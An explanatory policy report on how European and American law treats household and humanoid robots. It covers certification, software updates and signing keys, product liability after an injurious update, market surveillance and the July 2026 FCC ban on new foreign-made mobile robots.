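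The case is still relevant to certification because a maker's own staff produce much of the evidence. They write the hazard list, choose the tests and decide which results are a concern. An outside assessor who sees only the finished documents may never learn that someone removed a hazard or dropped a planned safeguard. One protection would be to require the maker to give the assessor every version of the hazard analysis, along with the safety lead's written objections. The assessor could also speak to the safety lead without managers present. When the maker assesses its own robot, nobody outside the company can make these checks.

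### Certificates for home humanoids

It is unclear whether any humanoid sold for home use is certified for moving around people. ISO has not yet published ISO 25785-1 or the revision of ISO 13482, so no robot can be certified under the final text of either. A maker could get a robot certified under the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, but that edition came out long before companies sold humanoids controlled by large neural networks.

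A robot's other approvals are easy to mistake for a safety certificate. A battery test covers fire risk, and a radio approval covers interference. A cybersecurity certificate may not cover the maker's servers, as the DJI Romo case showed. A certificate for a home humanoid is informative only if it identifies the standard and edition, the hardware model, the safety software version and the testing body. It should also state whether the tests involved stairs, children or a remote operator.

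More evidence may come from South Korea, where LG Electronics plans to unveil a two-legged robot in the first quarter of 2027 and is working with the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, a public body, to verify the safety of humanoid robots, according to *가전은 놓고 쓰지만 로봇은 돌아다닌다...LG전자, ‘안전 검증’ 나선다* (전, 2026). The headline contrasts appliances, which stay in place, with robots, which move around. LG could make the results more useful to buyers by publishing the test conditions and stating which future updates would require the institute to retest the robot.

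## European law on robot software, updates and liability

A maker can sell most robots in the European Union without a certificate from an outside body. The maker itself assesses the robot, declares that it meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE mark. If the maker follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, authorities presume the robot meets the requirements the standard covers.

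Suppose an importer supplies a Chinese-made humanoid robot in Germany in March 2027 and a family buys it. In May 2029 the maker sends out an update with a smoother walking program. After the update, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 m/s instead of 0.25, as in the earlier braking example. It fails to stop in time and knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist.

Four European laws could apply to this accident. Whether each one does depends mostly on when the maker or importer first supplied that individual robot in the EU, not on when the model was launched or when the accident happened.

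| Law | Start date | Does it cover this robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Products supplied or first used after 9 December 2026 | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | 20 January 2027 | Yes, unless the robot is a household appliance |
| Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Reporting only, unless a later change is large enough |
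| AI Act requirements for machinery (2024/1689, amended in 2026) | By 2 August 2028 | Probably not, because the robot is older |

### Machine or household appliance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It defines machinery broadly, as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. A humanoid fits this definition. But the regulation excludes household appliances "intended for domestic use" if they come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so whether the regulation covers it depends on whether it is also a household appliance, a term the regulation does not define.

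A maker could argue that a humanoid sold to wash dishes and fold laundry is as much a household appliance as a dishwasher. Ecovacs' *EU-Declaration of conformity* (2025) offers some support for this, since it classes one of the company's floor-cleaning robots among electrical appliances for household and similar purposes.

But a robot used at home can still count as machinery rather than a household appliance. EGMF's *Robotic Mowers*, a guide from the European garden machinery industry, lists the old Machinery Directive among the laws that apply to robotic mowers, even though many of these mowers work in private gardens. The law firm SKW Schwarz writes that humanoids are generally classified as machinery. In 2025 the testing company TÜV Rheinland certified Mornine, a humanoid made by the Chinese carmaker Chery's robotics unit AiMOGA, under the old directive, Robotics and Automation News reports.

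A humanoid robot is better classified as machinery than as a household appliance. It carries loads past people and has no single household task, and the regulation expressly aims to protect consumers as well as professional users. A maker that also sells the model to shops or hotels would find it especially hard to argue that the robot is meant for domestic use. Still, the case for calling a robot an appliance is strong enough that a maker might try it, particularly for a small wheeled robot that only does housework.

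The European Commission's new guide to the regulation could reduce the uncertainty, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the four chapters published so far cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines.

If a court ruled that the German family's robot was an appliance, the maker would still have to sell a safe product under the radio equipment rules and general consumer law. But the maker would avoid the Machinery Regulation's detailed duties on safety software.

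### Protecting and recording safety software

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires makers to design machinery with several protections for its software:

- The maker must identify the software and data on which safety depends, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders, where the risks call for it.
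- The machine must be able to show at any time, in an easily accessible form, which software it has installed that it needs to operate safely.
- It must collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, whether or not anyone authorised them.
- A log must record interventions and each version of the safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload.

The regulation does not specifically require secure boot or signed updates, but a maker would struggle to protect a connected robot adequately without them. Update files that outsiders can alter, like those described in the catalogue entry on Unitree's robots, would probably not meet its requirements.

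The duty to show the installed version is of limited help to the owner, because a hijacked robot can display a false version number. The regulation does not require remote attestation, so a maker could comply with a simple screen in the app.

The maker must keep the five-year log "exclusively" to demonstrate the robot's conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and the regulation gives the family no right to read it. The five-year period also applies only to versions of *safety* software. This is a problem in the German case because a maker might classify its walking program as ordinary software, even though the braking distance depends on it.

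Under the regulation, neither the machine nor its operators may change the limits of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard. The definition of "operator" includes people who operate, adjust, maintain or repair the machine, so it should also cover an employee who steers the robot from another country. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard either.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This rule is easy to apply to a robot that carries laundry between two rooms, but much harder to apply to a humanoid that accepts any spoken request and gains abilities with each update. The maker could define the humanoid's task as "housework", but that would rule out very little.

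The rules for stopping suit a humanoid better. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its actuators, which would make a standing humanoid fall. But the regulation allows the power to stay on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so a maker could justify a controlled crouch before the power goes off.

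Where relevant, makers must also adapt such autonomous machines to communicate their planned actions in a way people can understand. This partly addresses Lee's concern that people misread a robot's next movement, though the regulation has no test for it.

### When an outside body must assess the AI

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has designated for this work, to take part in the conformity assessment of only six categories of product. Two of the categories involve AI. These two cover safety components and embedded systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

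The maker can choose to have the notified body examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system, or check each robot individually. Individual checks would be impractical for a mass-produced robot.

According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026), only a robot's embedded AI system needs an outside assessment. If a network determines when the German family's robot must stop, the notified body would examine that network, and the maker would assess the arms, battery and stability itself. A certificate for an examined design lasts at most five years. During that time, any change that could affect the design's compliance with the requirements needs additional approval.

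Whether this applies to the family's robot depends on two disputed points. The first is whether "self-evolving" covers a network that the maker trains in advance and then freezes. Such a network does not learn in the home, but its behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer. The second is whether balancing is a safety function. There is a strong argument that it is for a humanoid that relies on its balance software to stop without falling.

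| Design | Outside assessment? |
|---|---|
| AI plans the chores, and a conventional controller enforces speed and distance limits | Probably not |
| A network trained in advance keeps the robot upright during a safety stop | Disputed |
| A network that continues learning in the home decides when to stop | Yes |

IBF Solutions reports that the editorial group had still not fully approved the drafts of the Commission's guide on AI safety functions in October 2026. Makers therefore have to design robots for 2027 without official guidance on these functions.

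The rule gives makers a reason to keep AI out of the safety functions, which is usually the safer design. But it also lets a maker sell a 41-kilogram walking robot for use around children without an outside examination if its safety controller does not use machine learning.

### Substantial modification and the maker's own updates

A software update can require a new conformity assessment only if it is a "substantial modification". To count as one, a change must meet all of several conditions in the Machinery Regulation.

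| Condition | Update of May 2029 |
|---|---|
| The change comes after sale and is physical or digital | Met |
| The maker did not foresee or plan it | Doubtful, because the maker wrote the update |
| It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk | Met, because the robot needs more room to stop |
| It requires either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength | Doubtful, because a longer detection distance might be enough |

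The second condition largely exempts makers from reassessing their own updates. A maker plans every update it sends, so on a literal reading none of them is a substantial modification. A narrower reading would exempt only changes that the maker considered in its original risk assessment. That would be safer, since a maker could otherwise announce "future updates" at the time of sale and then change anything. But a maker that wants to avoid a new assessment will prefer the literal reading.

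An update that escapes reassessment can still be unlawful. If a maker has reason to believe that a robot it has sold does not meet the requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall the robot immediately. If the robot presents a risk, the maker must also inform the authorities. It must keep its declaration of conformity up to date and ensure that robots still in production meet the requirements when the design changes. But the law does not require a check of the new walking program before it reaches thousands of homes.

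The rule on substantial modification affects changes made by others more than the manufacturer's own. Anyone who substantially modifies a robot takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including conformity assessment. This would apply to a company that sold altered firmware to make robots stronger. It might also apply to an AI supplier that replaced a cloud model without telling the manufacturer, because the manufacturer did not plan the change and the new model could create a hazard that requires a new protective device. But it is uncertain whether replacing software on a distant server counts as modifying the robot in the home.

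The law treats owners more leniently, since someone who modifies their own robot for private use does not become its manufacturer. Harishankar, who revived his disabled vacuum with his own scripts, would be exempt even if vacuums counted as machinery. The exemption preserves the freedom to repair a robot, but it also lets an owner remove a speed limit without having to reassess the modified robot.

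### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act originally placed machinery under its own requirements for high-risk AI as well as those in the Machinery Regulation. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed this. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

An AI system built into a product is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component or itself the product, and the product requires an outside conformity assessment. The final text of the amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) clarifies that AI used solely for convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A network that moves a humanoid's arms could therefore be a safety component even if its maker advertises it as a convenience.

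The second condition is more likely to exclude a home humanoid. If the robot's AI does not fall into one of the two machine-learning categories in the Machinery Regulation, the robot does not need an outside assessment and its AI is not classed as high-risk, even if a mistake could seriously injure someone.

For machinery with high-risk AI, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as relocating the protection rather than dropping it. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on:

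- risk management, training data and human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- quality management and automatic logs
- monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents

They must apply by 2 August 2028. For a robot supplied in March 2027, that deadline is more than 16 months away. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's own rules, including any required outside assessment, still cover the robot's AI safety functions.

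Monitoring after sale would probably have helped most in the German case. A maker required to collect data on near-misses might have noticed that robots were stopping later than before the May update. But whether older robots benefit depends on how the Commission drafts the transition rules.

Under the AI Act's transition rule, high-risk systems already on the market remain exempt until their design changes significantly. In the Council of the EU text, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a maker that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling identical ones. A humanoid whose AI changes every month would soon lose the exemption if authorities treated the updates as significant design changes.

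If the robot counted as a household appliance instead, it would probably avoid both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. The radio equipment rules remain in the part of the AI Act that applies directly, so in principle the full high-risk requirements could apply. But under the amendments, an outside assessment required only for reasons such as radio interference does not make a product's AI high-risk. Makers therefore have another reason to argue for the appliance exclusion, and the Commission has a good reason to reject it.

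Two general rules in the AI Act apply to robots whose AI is not high-risk, but neither limits a robot's speed or force. The Act bans AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of children or older people in ways likely to cause significant harm, which could matter for companion robots. Since 2 August 2026, makers have also had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious.

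### Security updates and the support period

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers of connected products to maintain the software after the sale. It covers the robot and the maker's remote data processing, such as the server an app needs to control the robot. This matters because the flaws in the DJI Romo and Shark services were on the makers' servers.

According to Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024), which reproduces the law, manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks and take them into account from planning to maintenance. They must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates during a support period. This period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. At the time of purchase, the buyer must be able to see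 the month and year in which the period ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release.

The law's rules on automatic updates are meant to balance security against the owner's control. Where automatic updates are appropriate, the annex reproduced by Springlex (2024) requires them to be on by default. The owner must have an easy way to turn them off, receive notice of new updates and be able to postpone them.

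Makers must also provide security updates separately from updates that change functions, "where technically feasible". The German family could then have accepted a fix for a Bluetooth flaw without accepting the new walking program. The maker might claim that it cannot separate the two. Unitree, for example, delivers both as firmware. The claim would be more convincing for a flaw inside the walking software than for one in the Wi-Fi setup.

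Recital 40 of the law, reproduced by Prighter, also limits this separation. It allows a maker, under certain conditions, to support only the latest version of a software product after a substantial modification. Users must be able to move to that version for free and without paying extra to adapt their equipment. An owner who distrusts the new version might then have to choose between accepting it and going without security fixes.

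The law's start date leaves early buyers with much less protection. According to EU Monitor's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the law applies in full only from 11 December 2027. The family's robot entered the market nine months earlier, so this law does not require its maker to observe a support period. A later update could change that if it affected the robot's compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or altered its intended purpose. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act does not exempt changes that the maker planned. A new walking program would probably not bring the robot under the law, but an update that turned it from a household helper into a carer for a disabled person might.

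The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. If a maker learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw, it must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. It must also inform affected users.

Even if this duty had existed at the time, it would not have applied to most of the flaws that researchers found in Unitree and Shark robots, because a demonstration on a researcher's own robot is not an attack. The other duties would have mattered more. SharkNinja would have struggled to argue that 141 days counted as fixing a flaw "without delay", and Unitree would have needed a contact address for security reports before Makris and Finisterre wrote to it.

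A maker that breaks the main requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is a serious threat to a company with assets or sales in Europe, but a bankrupt company cannot pay a fine or write an update. A maker that is closing down must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand, but the law does not require it to hand over its signing keys.

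The support period covers only security, so Vorwerk could probably still have closed Neato's cloud early under this law, provided it kept fixing security flaws in the vacuums. A walking program that brakes too slowly is a safety fault rather than a security flaw, so the maker's duty to correct it comes from the Machinery Regulation.

### Compensation for the visitor

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products supplied or first used after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Robots already on the market by then remain under the old rules, which were less clear about updates.

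The visitor can claim even though she did not buy the robot. She has to show that it was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under the 1985 rules, a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the maker's control, including updates, or from the maker's failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. Software counts as within the maker's control if the maker is able to send updates. A maker that holds the only signing key would therefore struggle to argue that its responsibility for the robot ended when the robot was sold.

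| Cause of the injury | Likely position of the maker |
|---|---|
| Its update makes the robot brake too slowly | Liable |
| It knows of a dangerous flaw and sends no fix | Liable, if it could have supplied one |
| An intruder uses a security flaw that makes the robot defective | Liable, even though the intruder also caused the damage |
| An AI supplier's new model makes the robot dangerous | Liable if it allowed the change, possibly together with the supplier |
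| The owner removes a speed limit | Probably not liable, unless the robot was already defective |
| A remote operator makes a careless movement | Uncertain; national negligence law may apply instead |

If the family had declined an update that would have fixed the brakes and one of them were then hurt, a court could reduce the family's compensation. The visitor's claim against the maker would not be reduced, because she had no say in whether the update was installed.

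Proof is the hardest part for the claimant because the maker holds the robot's logs, test results and software. The directive therefore lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

In some situations the burden then shifts to the maker. The court must presume that the robot was defective if:

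- the maker fails to disclose the evidence
- the visitor shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use

The court must also presume that the defect caused the injury if the defect is established and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effects despite the disclosure, for instance because the AI is so complex, she only has to show that they are likely. The maker can rebut each presumption.

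In the German case, the visitor would look for the robot's software version and braking distance before and after the May update. If the records show that the distance doubled with the update, she has strong evidence of a defect. The software log required by the Machinery Regulation would help, but the maker could object that the log is only for the authorities. A court might reject this objection, since the directive lets courts order a maker to disclose evidence it holds. The conflict between the two laws is still a weakness, because the log is most useful after an injury.

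A maker can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was within its control, unless national law excludes this defence. A maker might argue this about a neural network that fails in one unusual room. The defence would not succeed for the May update, because a simple braking test would have revealed the problem.

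The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not the loss of the defective robot itself. Someone whose vacuum stops working after a remote command, as Harishankar's did, would need to rely on the contract or consumer law.

### A maker outside Europe

If the maker is outside the EU, the visitor can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU, so she does not have to sue in China. Ecovacs, for example, names a company in Düsseldorf as its authorised representative. If there is no importer or representative, she can claim from the company that stored and shipped the robot. A shop can also become liable if it fails to name one of these companies within a month of her request. An importer may therefore have to pay for harm caused by an update that it neither wrote nor could have stopped,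 so it has good reason to demand notice of updates in its contract with the maker.

Authorities can also get information through companies inside the EU. Under the Machinery Regulation, an importer must keep the declaration of conformity for at least ten years and ensure that authorities can obtain the technical documents. If those documents include source code that an authority needs to check compliance, the importer must make the code available too. The EU's general market surveillance regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, lets authorities buy robots under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. A robot bought this way would need the same update as the family's robot for the test to be fair.

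After the accident, the German authority could proceed in steps:

1. It evaluates the robot if it has sufficient reason to believe that the robot presents a risk.
2. If the robot does not comply, it orders the company responsible to correct the fault within a reasonable period. An update restoring the old braking distance could be enough.
3. The company must apply the correction to all affected robots throughout the EU, not only in Germany.
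4. If it does nothing, the authority must have the robots withdrawn or recalled, or prohibit or restrict their sale.
5. If neither another country nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take suitable measures as well.

The authority can also demand action on a robot that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. This power is valuable for humanoids because the standards for them are incomplete. The rules on inspections and recalls already cover machinery sold under the old directive.

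The market surveillance regulation lets an authority require that a robot be made inoperable, but this is difficult in practice. The authority has no signing key, and the importer probably has none either. If the maker refuses to cooperate, the authority can stop new robots at customs and, where the risk is serious and nothing else works, have the sales website restricted. It cannot send a command to the robots already in people's homes, so it can only warn the owners and ask them to switch the robots off or return them.

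Giving the authority its own key would solve this problem but create a larger one, since anyone who stole the key could stop every robot of that model at once. It would be safer to require the maker to deposit a signed update with a trusted body in advance. The update would only make the robot sit down and stay there.

It is unclear whether any European authority has recalled a home robot because of its software, or whether any court has ruled on an injury caused by a robot's software update. Most of the duties that such a case would test do not yet apply. The closest precedent may be My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with an insecure Bluetooth connection. In 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency banned the doll as a concealed listening device and told parents to destroy it. The agency could end sales in Germany, but it had to rely on parents to disable the dolls already sold.

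## The American ban on new foreign-made robots, July 2026

The European rules in the German example apply to robots regardless of where they were made. In July 2026 the United States instead used its approval process for radio equipment to bar new models of most foreign-made mobile robots from its market.

Most electronic devices need an authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC also keeps the Covered List, which names equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety. Equipment on the list cannot receive a new authorisation. On 28 July the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list, except for any approved by the Department of War, the government's current name for the Defense Department.

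The FCC had to act because a 2019 law requires it to list whatever a National Security Determination identifies, and a group of security agencies convened by the White House had sent it one on robots the day before. The FCC (2026) explains in a fact sheet that it cannot update the list on its own. It had already added foreign-made drones in December 2025 and routers in March 2026.

The ban applies only to new models. Shops can keep importing and selling models the FCC had already authorised, and owners can keep using their robots. Federal agencies can still buy foreign robots. A bill introduced in 2026, the American Security Robotics Act, would restrict federal purchases of robots from China and other countries that the government classes as adversaries, but it does not cover robots in homes.

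Companies that sell covered robots without authorisation risk fines and seizure of their stock, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Wilful violations can lead to criminal prosecution.

### Which robots the ban covers

An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that meets four conditions, listed in Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*:

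1. It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
2. It operates at a distance from a human operator, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
4. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

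The software can run on the robot or on a remote server, and the definition expressly includes AI model weights. But a robot does not need AI to qualify. In August the FCC confirmed that warehouse vehicles that follow fixed paths may be covered, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

| New foreign-made machine | Covered? | Reason |
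|---|---|---|
| Humanoid or robot dog | Yes | The definition names both |
| Vacuum cleaner or lawn mower | Yes, if it meets the four conditions | No exemption |
| Pool-cleaning robot | No | Exemption for underwater vehicles |
| Surgical robot or powered wheelchair | No | Exemption for medical devices |
| Car, rail vehicle or drone | No | Exempt here; drones have their own entry |
| Fixed robot arm for industrial or medical use | No | Exemption for stationary robots |

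The ban also covers robot vacuums and mowers, which was easy to miss because the FCC confirmed it only in a separate list of questions and answers, as K&L Gates notes in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). This affects far more households than the ban on humanoids. According to Techlicious' *The US Just Banned Your Next Robot Vacuum and Lawn Mower*, the five biggest makers of robot vacuums are all Chinese, and a Chinese company now owns the Roomba brand too.

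A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it passes a test borrowed from the rules for federal purchases. The maker must manufacture the robot in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65% of the total cost of its parts, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029.

Parts from allied countries count as foreign, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). But the test does not depend on where the maker designed the robot or wrote its software. A robot built in Norway would fail whatever software it ran. Firmware written in Shenzhen would not disqualify a robot built in Ohio from American parts.

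Even American companies can find the test hard to pass. Matic, based in Mountain View, California, calls its vacuum cleaner the "most American" robot available, but the vacuum did not meet the 65% requirement when Koetsier wrote *'Most American' Robot Doesn't Yet Pass FCC 65% Made-In-America Rules*.

### How the ban nearly stopped security updates

A maker that changes an authorised device can often use the FCC's "permissive changes" procedure instead of applying for a new authorisation. Class I changes, which do not degrade the characteristics the maker reported to the FCC, generally require no filing. For Class II changes, the maker must submit test results and wait for the FCC's acknowledgement before selling the modified device.

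Since December 2025, the FCC's rules have excluded equipment on the Covered List from this procedure. Adding robots to the list therefore also affected models that people already owned. Sidley notes that without an exception, a robot authorised before 28 July could not have received even a Class I security patch. Unitree's September firmware for the G1 EDU might then have been unlawful on robots in the United States.

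The FCC had run into this problem with drones, and did not allow updates for them until a month after listing them. The original rules were meant to tighten control over risky equipment but could have made devices already in use less secure over time, as Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* explains.

The FCC issued a waiver for robots on the day of the ban. The waiver, announced in the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), permits until at least 1 January 2029 software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include updates that fix security flaws, keep the robot working or make it compatible with other operating systems.

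| Change to a robot authorised before 28 July 2026 | Does the waiver permit it? |
|---|---|
| Patch for a Bluetooth flaw | Yes |
| Update that shortens the braking distance | Probably, because it reduces the risk of injury |
| Update that adds a chore or makes the robot faster | Unclear |
| New safety processor or main computer | No |
| Software update after 1 January 2029 | Only if the FCC extends the waiver |

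The exclusion of hardware matters most for safety limits. *FCC Covered List Expands to include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (Kerai, 2026) says that if a maker replaces a "logic-bearing" part, the robot becomes a new model and needs a new authorisation. A maker that wanted to add a separate safety processor to a humanoid it already sells would probably need one too. It could still lower the speed limits in the robot's existing motor controllers, because that requires only new firmware.

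It is less certain how the waiver treats updates that add new abilities. A maker could describe almost any update as maintaining the robot's functions, and the FCC would not normally check, because a Class I change usually requires no filing. The waiver also doesn't require anyone to fix a flaw, and it doesn't bar a maker from sending a robot a walking program that brakes too slowly.

A robot's expected life is longer than the current waiver. Someone who buys one in December 2027 can count on the waiver for just over a year, whereas the European Cyber Resilience Act will generally require makers to supply security updates for at least five years. The FCC may well extend the waiver, since it has already moved the end date for drones from 2027 to 2029, but buyers cannot be sure that it will.

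### Conditional Approval

A maker that fails the test of American production can ask for Conditional Approval, which exempts a particular robot or class of robots from the list. The Department of War alone decides, and it must receive applications by 1 January 2028. Steptoe lists what applicants have to disclose, including:

- every owner with at least 5% of the company, the nationality of its directors and executives, and any influence by a foreign government
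- a detailed list of parts, and the country of origin of the parts, design and software
- who owns the intellectual property and who is responsible for software updates
- why the company doesn't make the robot in the United States, and which parts have only one supplier
- a plan with dates for American production, including investment, hiring and factory space

Steptoe's list includes no test of the robot, such as measuring its braking distance or impact force, or trying to break into its software. The item on software updates is the most relevant to who controls a robot after sale. The answer could help the Department by identifying who can change a safety limit, but it would not prevent that party from changing it.

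The review covers factories because the government is partly trying to create an American robot industry. The Department considers national security risks, supply chains and the applicant's "commitment to establishing trusted manufacturing capacity in the United States". Sidley describes this as industrial policy. The company must report its progress every quarter, and it can lose its approval and the right to apply again if it breaks the terms. It could therefore lose access to the American market for failing to build a promised factory, but the published terms do not link approval to whether its robots injure anyone.

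On 9 September 2026, six weeks after the ban, the FCC (2026) approved the first exemptions, for four robots from the Swedish company Husqvarna. They are lawn mowers, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. The FCC's notice gives no end date for these approvals, although the agency's approvals for routers expire.

*US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026) reports that 13 makers, most of them in industrial and logistics robotics, had received approval by 30 October, a count it takes from another German website. Matic was the only vacuum maker among them. Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, iRobot, Shark and Eufy had not been approved, and it is not publicly known whether they had applied. The FCC's September notice lists only successful applicants, so it does not show whether the Department has refused anyone.

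It is also unclear whether any company has challenged the robot ban in court. Commercial UAV News reports that in the nearest case, DJI, the Chinese maker of drones and the Romo vacuum, petitioned a federal appeals court on 20 February 2026 to review the FCC's drone listing, which DJI called "procedurally and substantively flawed". A ruling for DJI could weaken the robot ban, since the FCC used the same procedure for both.

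### The government's evidence

The determination makes two arguments, one about cybersecurity and the other about supply chains. On cybersecurity, it warns that foreign-made robots could spy on Americans or that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". According to K&L Gates, the determination cites these incidents: the flaw that exposed thousands of household robots in early 2026, the wireless flaw in Unitree's robots, and the remote-access service on a robot dog.

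These flaws support the claim that an outsider could take over a robot in someone's home. They are much weaker evidence that foreign production caused the flaws, because robots built in Texas could have run the same firmware and connected to the same servers.

SharkNinja is an American company, but the flaw in its service for Shark vacuums exposed far more robots than DJI's flaw did. SharkNinja's new models also need approval if it makes them abroad, but moving production to the United States would not have fixed the flaw, which was on the server.

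The incidents K&L Gates describes also do not include an attack by a foreign government, but that does not make one unlikely. A Chinese maker could face legal pressure to help its government, and a signed update from the maker would pass all the robot's checks. The determination would be more convincing on this point if it had focused on who holds the signing key.

The supply-chain argument fits the ban better. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, so a trade dispute could cut American buyers off from new robots, spare parts, and software updates for the robots they already own. More American production would reduce the risk of losing access to new robots and parts. It would also reduce the risk of losing updates if the companies that build the robots also write and sign the software.

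### Objections and Unitree's account

China has criticised the ban as harmful to its interests, according to News Radio 570 WWNC's *FCC Bans Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Security Concerns* (2026). Chinese analysts also argue in the Global Times that it could slow American research. The newspaper is state-run and has an obvious interest in the matter, but the argument has some merit, because much of the research on safety filters for humanoids has used Unitree's inexpensive G1.

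Companies may still import small batches of unauthorised prototypes for development and testing, provided they do not sell them, according to Skadden's *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed cutting the limit for foreign-made robots from 4,000 units to 40. Forty units might be enough for one laboratory's experiments but not for a trial in hundreds of homes, and evidence from such trials is what household robots most lack.

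The big vacuum and mower brands seem to have been caught off guard, as TechRadar's *'We are seeking further clarity'* reports. None of the companies that replied to Vacuum Wars announced a specific change to its American plans. Roborock launched a new vacuum in the United States after showing it at the IFA trade fair in Berlin, presumably because the FCC had authorised it before the ban. Buyers may therefore notice little until the authorised models become outdated.

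Several American robot companies welcomed the ban in statements the FCC collected and published. Evan Beard, who runs Standard Bots, called it one of the strongest technology-security actions in modern American history. These companies also benefit from having fewer foreign competitors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* describes the result as "a protected commercial market" in which American makers can build secure and affordable robots.

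Three days after the ban, Unitree updated the prospectus for its Shanghai stock-market listing. It warned investors that its future models might be unable to enter the United States but stressed that its main existing products remained authorised, according to Ma (2026), in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*. Both points are plausible. The ban left the current G1 on sale, but Unitree updates its range quickly and would lose customers if it could offer them only old hardware.

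Drones give some idea of how large the effect could be. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% from a year earlier after the drone listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. Tariffs and other restrictions may explain part of the fall, but it still suggests that sales can drop well before all existing models are out of date.

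### Should the place of production decide?

A government has practical reasons to judge a robot by where its maker builds it. An official can check a factory and a list of parts, while a review of the software may be out of date after the next update. A ban on a whole category is harder to evade than a ban on named companies, which can sell through a new brand. A government also has more power over a maker with a factory and employees in the country. A court could order that maker to correct a dangerous update and seize its property if it refused, while an importer without the signing key could do much less to correct the update.

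But where a robot is made is a poor guide to who controls its software. A Chinese-owned company could build a robot in the United States from American parts, keep the signing key in China and avoid the ban, while a Norwegian or South Korean maker with better security would need special permission. The government's earlier rule for connected cars uses a more precise test. It applies to technology linked to China or Russia, as Sidley notes, and it gave carmakers time to adapt.

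The ban may also keep robots with weaker protections on sale for longer. Unitree's authorised models can stay on the market without Conditional Approval, despite the weakness reported in their update files, but a successor with secure boot and a separate safety processor would need that approval.

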